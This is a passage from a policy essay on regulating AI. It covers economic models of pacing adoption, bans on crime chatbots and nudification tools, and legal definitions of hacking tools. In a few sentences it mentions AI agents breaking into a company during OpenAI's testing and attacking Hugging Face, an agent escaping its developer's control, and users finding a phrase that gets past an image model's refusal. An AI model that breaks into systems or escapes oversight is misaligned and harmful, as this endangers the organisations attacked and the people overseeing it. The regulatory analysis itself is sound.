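N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, pλ is the chance of a disaster this year, and s is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The square bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which is the future output of the old technology plus damage of h times N, minus the N that the new technology still produces. The interest rate r and the growth rates g_O and g_N convert future amounts into present values.

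Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with p at 20%, λ at 5%, s at one half, an interest rate of 4%, and growth of 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new. The damage h varies from 1 to 5 across sectors. At the initial p, a sector with h at 1 should switch only when the new technology is 25% better than the old. A sector with h at 5 should not switch until p has fallen below 14%, however good the technology becomes. Adoption across all sectors takes about 40 years.

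If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption in this model for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a sector that is stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers more each year. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of that value.

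Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that this result depends on damage rising with capability. If damage stays constant, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They think the link is realistic for AI. It probably is for hacking, since a better model finds more flaws, although defenders can use it to find them too.

The 40 years should not be taken literally. Acemoglu and Lensman offer the figures as a simple illustration and stress how uncertain they are. The same condition implies that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years before starting, but companies have not waited.

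Their results on regulation are more useful here. A company bears only part of the harm it causes, so companies adopt AI too early, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that floods social media with disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax across sectors delays everyone, but the companies that bear the least harm themselves still adopt first. Such a tax gives the best result only if the companies that do the most harm to society also suffer the most from it. Someone who sells a chatbot for committing crimes clearly doesn't meet this condition, because they lose nothing when a hospital's records are locked.

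A different tax for each sector would solve the problem. It would equal

pλs(h − c)N/(r − g_N)

where c is the part of the damage h that the company bears itself. To set it, the government would need to know h and c for every sector. A simpler policy is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and leave the others free. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that usually means supervised testing, but it is really a temporary ban on some uses. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation when companies bear only part of the harm. Combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

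The appendix also compares the two policies in the worst case, when the most harmful sectors are the most eager to adopt. In that case, the best uniform tax stops every sector from adopting until a certain date and lets them all adopt afterwards. A targeted ban does at least as well, because the government can choose which sectors must wait. The government needs only a rough idea of which uses are dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman think governments have one. The European Union's AI Act, for example, already has special rules for high-risk uses.

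This supports targeting, but slowing adoption is different from the slowdown that Amodei and others want. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whatever the government does, and it harms people only through the sectors that use it. The model has no equivalent of K and doesn't cover an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it, so we can't use it to judge whether a ban could replace a limit on frontier development.

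The ban in the model also differs from a ban on crime tools. It ends once people are confident that the technology is safe, whereas nobody would plan to legalise criminal chatbots after a decade without incidents. Companies in the model obey the ban, while sellers of criminal chatbots already break the law.

Acemoglu and Lensman make one remark that favours replacing a slowdown with a ban. They leave out people's choices about how to use the technology, but they note that faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. The ban in the invented example had the same effect, since it raised the level of K needed to justify a slowdown.

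### Bans, taxes and liability when research can change direction

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) presents a model in which researchers choose between two competing technologies and government policy affects their choice. Either technology may be harmful, and people find out only by using it. In each of two periods, research may raise a technology's value by a fixed amount. The harm is larger than one gain but smaller than two. For example, if each gain is 10 and the harm is 15, a harmful technology is worth −5 after one gain and +5 after two.

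This produces a reason to keep working on a technology that is known to be harmful, which Gans calls doubling down. Suppose the leading technology has had one success and turned out to be harmful, while its rival has not yet worked. It seems natural to move most of the researchers to the rival, but the rival may be harmful too. Gans finds that most researchers should stay with the leader if the probability that the rival is harmful exceeds

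(harm − gain from one success) / harm

With the numbers above, that is 5/15, or one third.

Gans then compares four ways to regulate a technology after people discover it is harmful. A ban on research is the worst, because people keep using the existing harmful version. A pause in training frontier models has the same weakness. A ban on use does better because it stops the harm. It also ends the research, since nobody can sell the results.

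A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because it discourages people from using the current version but lets them use a later one whose benefits exceed its harm. Liability, which makes people pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax. The government in this model taxes a technology only once it is known to be harmful, but the prospect of paying damages also makes people careful with the rival technology, whose effects are still unknown.

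A ban on use ranks third out of four, but the ranking assumes that enough progress can make a harmful technology worth having. Gans writes that if the harm is too large for that, nobody should use the technology once its harm is known, and the case for prohibition is stronger. Use C in the invented example does 16 times as much harm as good, and progress would not help, because better crime tools would enable worse crimes.

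Liability also works only if the defendant can be found and can pay. Gans allows for limited funds by capping the payment at what the technology earns, so someone who gains 10 and causes 15 of harm pays 10. Even with this cap, liability does at least as well as the tax. But an anonymous seller on a criminal forum will usually pay nothing. Gans concedes in a footnote that even liability is an optimistic assumption in practice, and that this is one reason bans are easier to impose.

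*Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm*, by Immordino, Pagano and Polo, reaches a compatible conclusion by varying the probability of harm. When harm is unlikely, the government should leave innovators alone. As harm becomes more likely, the government should first penalise harmful uses and then require permission in advance, on increasingly strict terms. The paper also finds that rules should be softer where firms are still innovating, because strict rules discourage useful research as well.

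A legislator could reasonably combine these results by making AI companies liable for careless harm and banning products that have almost no lawful purpose. This would still leave harms that arise inside a company before anyone adopts the product, which are the main worry of those who support pacing. Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's don't cover these harms, because both assume that harm comes only from use.

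### Learning from use and undoing mistakes

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's harms simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal, because waiting teaches people nothing if they can discover the harms only by using AI.

This model also has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and with probability p it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second. If everyone uses it and they can give it up should it prove harmful, the expected value of adopting is

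b − pd + w(1 − p)b

where w is the weight people put on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on if AI turns out to be safe.

Suppose b is 10, d is 40 and the two periods count equally. If people couldn't learn from using AI, they should adopt it only if p is below 25%. Because they can learn and then stop, they should adopt it if p is below 40%. When p is between 25% and 40%, they accept an expected loss in the first period for the chance to learn.

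If adoption is permanent, however, people should adopt AI everywhere at once only if p is below about 14%. If p is 20%, they should begin with about two thirds of full adoption and wait for the results. What they learn is worth less than when adoption is reversible, because they can't use it to undo earlier adoption.

If tests can reveal the harm before release, there is no need to hurry the release to learn about it. Gans calls learning from such tests "lab learning" and thinks it works well where the laboratory resembles the real world, as with physical products. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test will not show what happens to students' motivation after years of having AI do their homework.

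A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so there is a stronger case for caution before releasing one than before releasing an equally capable model that the company runs itself. The July break-in also makes it harder to separate testing from use.

The need to learn from experience is no reason to delay a ban on cybercrime tools, because we already know that attacks on hospitals are harmful. For uses whose effects are unknown, it is a reason to avoid both a broad ban and a broad slowdown, unless the government uses the delay for research that would reveal the harms.

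Some regulations are also easier to reverse than others. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026), governments can correct rules that prove too strict but may be unable to correct the consequences of rushing. This is a good argument for a waiting period, which a government can shorten if it proves unnecessary, but a weaker one for rules that drive researchers out of a field, because those researchers may not come back.

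### Confining AI to safe domains

Acemoglu has since proposed something broader than a ban on a few uses. As Gans describes it in their October exchange, Acemoglu wants to restrict how AI is used, while the industry relies on guardrails in training. Companies would keep AI within safe domains and treat it more like a laboratory-made pathogen than an everyday tool. The proposal follows from his view that AI agents misbehave because of distorted training. He writes in Agenda Magasin that he sees no convincing sign that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. In terms of the invented example, he thinks K is low or that companies can reduce it without slowing down.

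Dhar and Sedoc (2026) take a similar position in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They think it is practically impossible for the technology itself to guarantee good behaviour, so they want legislation and company monitoring to control how people use it. They base this on several years of building a system in which a team of AI agents values companies' shares, each doing one simple task. That setting is sheltered compared with giving an agent access to the whole internet. They want the rules to prevent foreseeable harms, but nobody had chosen to use the agents that attacked Hugging Face for that purpose.

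Confinement allows people to do only what someone has approved, whereas an application ban allows anything the law does not forbid. If the government in the example approved only use A, and criminals ignored the rule as often as they ignored the ban, the net result would be 50 instead of 90, because the 40 from use B would be lost. Confinement might also reduce K, because an agent that cannot reach outside systems cannot attack them. If it reduced K by 60%, it would do better than the ban alone when K was above about 67 before the reduction.

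Gans replies that confinement is "basically anti-experimentation". He argues that such a rule would have made most of what people now do with AI impossible, and would have left the few remaining experiments to a few organisations. He admits he is biased, because he expects the rule would have stopped a startup he has an interest in. He would deal with the risks after they appear, and is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions.

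Gans is right that regulators who approve uses in advance will tend to approve too few, because they can count the harms of a new use more easily than benefits that nobody has discovered yet. His comparison with people is less convincing, because a bad employee is one person, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it, and thousands of copies can act on it at once. Dealing with harm afterwards also works only if the first instance is small enough to survive, which supporters of pacing doubt.

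A government could restrict AI agents that act on outside systems and leave chatbots alone, then allow the agents in more domains as evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman mention a version of this as a topic for future work. They write that if early use teaches people how to use a technology safely, it may make sense to try it in a few sectors first.

### Steering without bans

Governments can also change what companies build without banning anything. In a July essay, translated in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), Acemoglu proposes that governments tax labour and capital at the same rate, subsidise demonstration projects for worker-friendly AI, tax digital advertising to weaken the dominant companies, and set up markets that pay experts for high-quality data. All four measures are meant to make tools for teachers or electricians more profitable compared with automation. None would do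 much about the hospital gang, because its business doesn't depend on how labour is taxed.

Government purchases can have large, sometimes unintended effects. In his paper on direction, Gans recounts how light-water nuclear reactors came to dominate. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, so private companies invested in them for power stations as well, and other designs fell behind. A government that buys a lot of AI for its army or hospitals may similarly steer what everyone else develops.

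Another method is to control who gets computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects that officials can count, a few companies dominate key steps in making them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Computing power is unusual in that it serves both kinds of regulation, since a government could give more of it to projects it considers beneficial or use it to change the overall pace of AI progress. Controlling it is of little use against crime tools, though. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little computing power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

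Governments can also favour defensive technology, which reduces the damage attackers can do. Gans recommends general investment in cybersecurity in his paper on learning, and notes that a government able to limit the damage has less need to find out in advance how bad it will be. For example, a government could pay for AI systems that find and repair flaws in the software hospitals use, or arrange for defenders to get a new model some weeks before everyone else.

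Suppose that spending on defence halved the harm from use C in the example. This would prevent as much harm as the ban does, and security researchers would keep the 5 units of benefit, so the result would be 95 before subtracting the cost of the programme. The government would not need to identify any criminals. Better defences would also prevent some of the harm in K, because repairing a hospital's software makes it harder for both gangs and escaped AI agents to break in.

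## Choosing which actor and which act to prohibit

Better defences would leave the hospital gang's supplier in business. To stop the supplier, a government has to decide whose conduct to prohibit, and at what stage. A developer trains a model and releases it, a seller turns it into a product, customers keep copies or buy subscriptions, and some of them commit crimes with it. A law that applies early in this chain can prevent more harm, but it also restricts more people who have done nothing wrong.

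### From training to use

A rule about training applies to developers, including anyone who retrains an open-weight model. Legislators have to choose whether the rule prohibits an ability or a purpose. To enforce a ban on an ability, a prosecutor only needs to show that the model has it, for example with a hacking test. To enforce a ban on a purpose, the prosecutor has to show what the developer was trying to make. The best evidence is in training data, internal messages and test results, which the developer holds, so a regulator would need the power to demand them. A ban on a purpose would still allow models built for a hospital's security staff, who need the same hacking ability as a gang attacking the hospital. But it would almost never apply to a large AI company, because none of them trains a model for the purpose of robbing hospitals.

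When a company releases a model, either by opening it to customers or by publishing the weights, the law can require adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, whatever the company intended. Evidence is easier to get, because a regulator's staff can test whether the model will write a fake login page. Deciding how good the safeguards have to be is harder, since a determined user can get around most of them. Strict safeguards also hinder lawful customers. For example, the model may refuse a security researcher's request because it looks like an attack.

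A ban on selling AI tools for crime is easier to enforce because sellers produce evidence against themselves when they tell customers what a product does. Adverts on criminal forums, instructions and replies to customers show a chatbot's purpose better than its code does. One seller may supply hundreds of gangs, so a single conviction can prevent many crimes. If the prosecutor has to prove that the seller offered the tool for crime, few lawful businesses need to worry, though companies that sell attack software for testing a customer's own systems will want careful wording. However, many sellers are anonymous or abroad, which weakens this approach. Some also give their tools away, so the offence should cover free supply.

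A ban on possession applies to anyone who has a copy. Possession is easy to prove once police have the device, and the charge is useful when they arrest a gang before its first attack. The people most at risk of wrongful prosecution are researchers who collect criminal software to study it and people who received a file they never asked for. The ban also fits poorly with AI that runs on someone else's computer, because a gang that subscribes to a criminal chatbot logs in with a password and never has a copy of the software.

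A rule about use applies to the people who commit the crime. The prosecutor has to prove that they intended to break in or defraud, as in other hacking and fraud cases, and the evidence comes from the victim's computers and the AI provider's account records. Lawful users have little to fear, but prosecutors usually have to wait until someone has done harm or tried to.

### Regulating use or regulating models

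People were arguing about this choice well before the pacing proposals of 2026. When the EU was considering rules for general-purpose models, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI objected that governments ban malware rather than regulate the C programming language, which people can use to write it (quoted in Willison 2023). a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* similarly argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but legislators have not created a separate legal regime for making hammers. Mistral sells AI models and a16z invests in AI startups, so both would gain from this approach.

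A better reason for regulating use is that a model often can't distinguish a lawful request from a harmful one. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of fake reviews, which the US Federal Trade Commission bans. A real customer and a spammer may ask for help with a review in the same words. The commission pursues the spammer and leaves the model's developer alone. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the makers of general tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. He would instead regulate applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

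The economist Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, would have existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, oversee AI's consequences in their own fields, not how companies build it. Furman doubts that regulators could steer AI in the way Acemoglu wants, because they can rarely predict whether an advance will replace workers. He presents his principles as a way to speed up AI development while keeping it safe. Many people who favour rules about use share this aim, so supporters of pacing should not expect such rules to slow frontier development.

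Mensch's comparison of language models to programming languages supports a ban on products as well as on uses, since malware is a product. But his claim that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified different rules has become harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a company while OpenAI was running a test, which no programming language has done.

The usual objection to regulating only use is that the authorities detect misuse too late. Police hear about a gang's attack on a hospital only after the patient records are locked. The threat of punishment may still deter a gang, but only if it expects the police to catch it. For example, if a gang stands to gain $1 million and sees a 2% chance of conviction, it will go ahead unless it dreads conviction more than losing $50 million. Punishment also doesn't help if the harm is too large to repair, or if nobody intended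 it.

Offences that apply before a break-in, such as possessing a tool in order to commit a crime, allow the authorities to act somewhat earlier. The company that runs the model can also act early, by monitoring use and closing a gang's account while the gang is still preparing. But a government that requires this monitoring is regulating the company's conduct as well as how people use the model.

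Jeremie Harris, who has advised governments on AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that nobody can count all the uses of a model like the one behind ChatGPT, so a regulator who takes them one by one is playing "whac-a-mole". He was talking about the more extreme risks, which he thinks come from the model itself, and about those he is probably right. A ban on crime tools is easier to defend, because a legislator only has to name one harmful use.

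Rules about use can also cover far more people than rules about models, a complaint that Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses. A reporting rule for the largest models applies to a few companies, whereas a rule for high-risk uses may apply to every clinic, bank and school that buys AI software. This is a fair criticism of laws that make all users assess risks and keep records, but a much weaker one of a narrow ban, which adds no duties for users who aren't committing a crime.

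According to Fortune (2026), regulators who rely on tests before release can't foresee every context in which an AI system might operate, or what it might do with tools that didn't exist when they certified it. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use, similar to how governments regulate driving and medicine. For a ban on crime tools, this is an argument for a continuing duty to respond to reported misuse, as well as a duty to have safeguards at release.

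### The first bans in Europe and Texas

Most bans written so far for AI applications concern manipulation, surveillance or sexual images. They are still useful to someone drafting a cybercrime ban, because their drafters also had to choose an actor, an act and a mental element, meaning the intention or knowledge a prosecutor must prove.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the oldest of these, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's changes on the full text. The original article listed eight prohibited practices, including manipulation, scoring people by their social behaviour, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Most of the prohibitions cover both supplying the system and using it. The ban on live facial recognition in public places covers only use for law enforcement, with exceptions,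 so a company may still sell the cameras and the software. The ban on manipulation applies to systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm.

In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 5 of the EU AI Act. They apply the prohibitions to general-purpose systems too, and advise providers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a company can't break Article 5 merely by training a model.

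The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* takes almost the opposite approach to the mental element and mostly bans intentional harms. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. This would cover a chatbot whose maker wants it to talk customers into crime, but probably not the one the hospital gang uses, because the gang has already decided to commit the crime.

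Other parts of the Act require even more proof. They prohibit AI systems developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of violating constitutional rights, or of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes (Texas Legislature, 2025). A company is not liable just because someone else misused its system. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

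The Act still reaches many companies. According to Alston & Bird, it applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI in the state. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that the Act combines a few narrow prohibitions with wider powers of investigation, and they expect many companies to come under review. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data and safeguards. This helps with the main difficulty of an intent test, which is finding out what the developer intended.

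### Britain's ban on tools for child abuse images

Britain's prohibition covers the most steps in the chain. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence throughout the UK to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights almost certainly counts. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as aimed at models optimised for such images.

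People accused of possessing or supplying such a tool will have to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The prosecutor will not have to prove that they knew. Someone who received the tool without asking for it will also have a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The law provides further defences for people working to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator Ofcom.

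The rule places much of the risk of a mistake on the accused. Parliament could justify this because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own a tool made for child abuse images. The same rule would be much harsher for software that finds security flaws, since many people need it for their jobs. The courts will also have to decide what it means to possess a service. If a subscription counts as possession, the law would cover a gang that has a password to the tool but no copy of it.

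### Fake nude images under British, EU and US law

Apps that turn an ordinary photo into a realistic nude are the closest parallel to cybercrime tools. Sellers advertise them for a harmful purpose, but similar technology has lawful uses, such as trying on clothes virtually or simulating anatomy for doctors.

Britain first targeted people who use AI tools to make fake intimate images. In February 2026 it became an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament had passed this law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to make sexualised images, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Also in February 2026, the ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) set out a further offence for the people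 responsible for the tools.

This offence, also in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, but it does not cover possession. It applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use, so a seller's private intentions matter little. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without consent. Directors and managers who consent to their company's offence are also guilty. A company that only hosts the tool is not liable as long as it removes the tool promptly after learning what it is.

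The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their explicit consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers, roughly the companies that put a system on the market, break these bans if they supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. They also break them if they supply a system without adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

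People who use a system in their work, whom the Act calls deployers, break the bans only if they use it in order to make this material. Producing it by accident does not break the bans, and neither does lawful use of a badly protected system. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is mainly a matter for national criminal law.

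The European Union's new rule bans AI apps whose only purpose is nudification, but for general image models it requires safeguards. The negotiator Michael McNamara's description of the result as "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", in the European Parliament's *AI Act* statement, is therefore accurate only for the single-purpose apps. According to the regulation's preamble, providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate and manipulate images.

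An app that undresses people in uploaded photos illustrates how much the mental element matters. On its website, its developer calls it a tool for artists, and users must tick a box confirming that the person in the photo agrees.

In Texas, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer's sole intent was to produce illegal images. The developer could point to the artists and the consent box, and might well win. In Britain, a reasonable person would surely conclude that the app is for making fake intimate images, and the prosecutor doesn't have to address consent. The seller would then have to prove that providing a box anyone can tick amounted to taking all reasonable steps. The EU requires such an app to reliably collect and demonstrate consent, so the box would probably fail there too.

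Now suppose the product is a general image model that refuses to make nudes, until users discover a phrase that gets past the refusal. The Texas test doesn't cover it, and the British one probably doesn't either, because nobody would think the company supplies the model for making nudes. The EU rule may cover it, depending on how easily the trick works and how quickly the company responds. The EU rule covers many more products, but a company has to guess what a regulator will consider adequate.

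California's AB 621 targets service providers. A company that provides services to a deepfake pornography site is presumptively liable if it has not stopped within 30 days of receiving evidence about the site. This rule is easy to adapt to crime tools, because even an anonymous seller of a criminal chatbot has to rent servers from someone.

| Law | Who may not do what | Mental element | Maximum penalty | In force |
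|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original Article 5 | Providers and deployers may not supply or use listed systems | For manipulation, a harmful effect is enough | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for small firms) | February 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2025 |
| EU bans on nude and child abuse images | Providers may not supply the systems; deployers may not use them for this purpose | Provider: intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards. Deployer: purpose | The same | December 2, 2026 |
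| Texas AI governance act | Developers, distributors and deployers may not cause listed harms | Intent, for some harms sole intent | $200,000 per violation that the company can't fix; $40,000 a day if it continues | January 1, 2026 |
| British ban on child abuse image tools | Nobody may make, adapt, possess or supply them | The accused must prove ignorance of what they had or supplied | 5 years in prison | Not yet in force in July 2026 |
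| British ban on nudification tools | Nobody may make, adapt or supply them | What a reasonable person would conclude | 3 years in prison | June 29, 2026 |
| California AB 621 | Companies may not keep serving deepfake pornography sites | Knowledge or recklessness, which the law presumes 30 days after notice | $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice | January 1, 2026 |

These laws have produced little enforcement to learn from. The new EU bans began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so they are only days old. British police have had an offence to enforce since June, but the Home Office's guidance on how to apply it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), came out on October 15. The older parts of Article 5 have applied for longer, though the EU conceded this July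 that member states had been late in setting up the national bodies that oversee the AI Act.

Prosecutors can sometimes act without a new ban. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's existing law on unfair business practices. A legislator should check what older laws already cover before adding an offence, especially for hacking, which has been a crime for decades.

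### The slow route through the United Nations

International bans take much longer. Under a UN arms convention, governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

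The convention works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision, and several of them want the weapons. The governments also disagree about whether to prohibit certain weapons altogether or only certain uses of them, much as legislators disagree about whether to restrict AI models or their uses.

The same convention did produce a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies were widely using them. The ban covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". An army therefore can't avoid the ban by giving the laser a second purpose, though a developer in Texas might avoid the "sole intent" test that way. Anyone drafting a ban on crime tools could borrow the laser ban's wording.

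Hardly any government would openly defend criminal chatbots, so an international agreement on cybercrime tools should be easier to reach than one on weapons. But national governments have no reason to wait for one. The EU's bans on nude and child abuse images took effect less than five months after they were adopted. An international agreement to slow frontier AI would probably be more like one on weapons, since the leading countries would have to give up something they want.

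### Matching the prohibition to the harm

For cybercrime, the best act to prohibit first is supplying the tools, because sellers leave evidence and each may equip many gangs. The offence should also cover people who adapt a model for crime, because otherwise a gang could avoid the ban by making its own tool. A reasonable-person test seems better than a sole-intent test, provided security companies have a clear defence. Possession should be an offence only if the prosecutor can prove a criminal purpose. Imposing duties on those who release models would extend the law to general-purpose models, but it would burden lawful users more.

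| What to prohibit | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Training a model to have an ability | The ability has few lawful uses, developers can leave it out without ruining the model, and a single misuse could be catastrophic |
| Releasing a model without adequate safeguards | The misuse is foreseeable, a regulator can reproduce it in a test, and the provider can still correct the model after release |
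| Making or adapting a tool for crime | The tool differs visibly from lawful products, and messages or training data show what it is for |
| Selling or supplying a crime tool | Sellers advertise the purpose, each has many customers, and the authorities can reach the sellers or the companies that host them |
| Possessing a crime tool | Almost nobody has a good reason to own one, or the prosecutor can prove a criminal purpose, and customers keep copies of their own |
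| Using AI to commit a crime | Lawful users need the same ability, police can find the offenders, and each crime is small enough for punishment afterwards to be worthwhile |
| Continuing to serve a known seller | The seller is anonymous or abroad but depends on hosting or payment companies within the law's reach |
| None of these, but limit development itself | The harm can arise during training or testing, with no seller and no criminal user |

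## Defining a cybercriminal AI tool in law

Software that breaks into computers works the same way for a criminal as for a tester the owner has hired. Nmap, for example, is a free program that lists the computers on a network and the services they run. A hospital's security staff can use it to find forgotten machines that need repairs, and a gang can use it to find and attack the same machines. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a paper for Germany's informatics society, cites the German law professor Alexander Roßnagel's comparison of such software to a set of lock picks. A break-in is a crime because the owner has not agreed to it, and nobody can discover that by examining the program.

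AI makes the difficulty worse because an AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can do many jobs, whereas an older hacking program does a recognisable one. "Find a way into this network and tell me what you can reach" is a normal request from either a tester or a thief. Legislators were trying to define hacking tools long before such agents existed, and their attempts show which wordings work.

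### "Primarily for the purpose"

The most influential wording comes from the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries signed in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 requires them to punish people who make, sell, obtain, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" any of four offences: breaking into a computer, intercepting data, damaging data and disrupting a system. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted without right and intended the program to be used to commit one of these offences. Possessing such a program with the same intention is also punishable.

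The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001). The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool met this test. They also rejected covering every tool, because guilt would then depend only on the accused's intent. They expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools.

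Article 6 also exempts "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorised testing is only an example of a lawful purpose, so a researcher who works without the owner's agreement does not automatically break the article, but the treaty doesn't expressly protect that researcher. Countries may opt out of most of the article if they still punish the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes for use in crime.

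The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which countries began to sign in Hanoi in October 2025, has nearly the same rule and the same exception in Article 11. The final text is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Legislators have learned little from the convention so far. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, call it untested and report that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how outside groups may take part in its meetings. Governments will meet again this coming January to consider negotiating a protocol, which Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, regards as another opportunity for Russia to pursue its efforts to control information. Such efforts matter for the testing exception because each country decides what "without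 right" and "authorised" mean, so a government that dislikes security researchers could sign the treaty and still prosecute them.

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems gave member countries until September 2015 to adopt a similar rule. Its Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, repeats the Budapest wording about design and intention but does not require countries to punish minor cases or mere possession. In the preamble, the EU accepts that a tool made for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a product, may still be particularly suitable for crime. It therefore requires direct intent, meaning that the accused must want the crime to happen, not just know that it might.

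### "Likely to be used" in Britain

Britain went further than the treaty. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits making, adapting or supplying any "article" with the intention that it be used for a computer offence. It also prohibits supplying an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. An article can be a program or data, and it need not have been designed for crime. Parliament added the section through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

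The word "likely" creates legal uncertainty for anyone who supplies the same tool to many people. Suppose a lecturer gives a hacking tool to 200 students, each of whom independently has a 2% chance of misusing it. Misuse of any one copy is unlikely, but the probability that at least one student misuses the tool is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The lecturer's liability therefore depends on whether a court considers each copy separately or all of them together.

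Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service reduces the risk by telling prosecutors to consider factors such as whether companies sell the tool openly and whether many people use it lawfully. This gives a lecturer some reassurance, but the guidance isn't part of the Act, and the service can change it without Parliament's approval.

The original offence of obtaining a tool also did not cover someone who wanted it only for their own crimes. Parliament closed this gap in 2015 to comply with the EU directive, according to the official notes, *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse*. The section now covers a gang member who downloads a crime tool, even if they have not yet used it.

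### Germany's purpose test

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code dates from 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares a computer offence by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose "purpose" (*Zweck*) is to commit it. Germany's upper house warned at the time that the section was very broad and might not protect people who use hacking tools to test security. The government kept the wording, and three people challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG).

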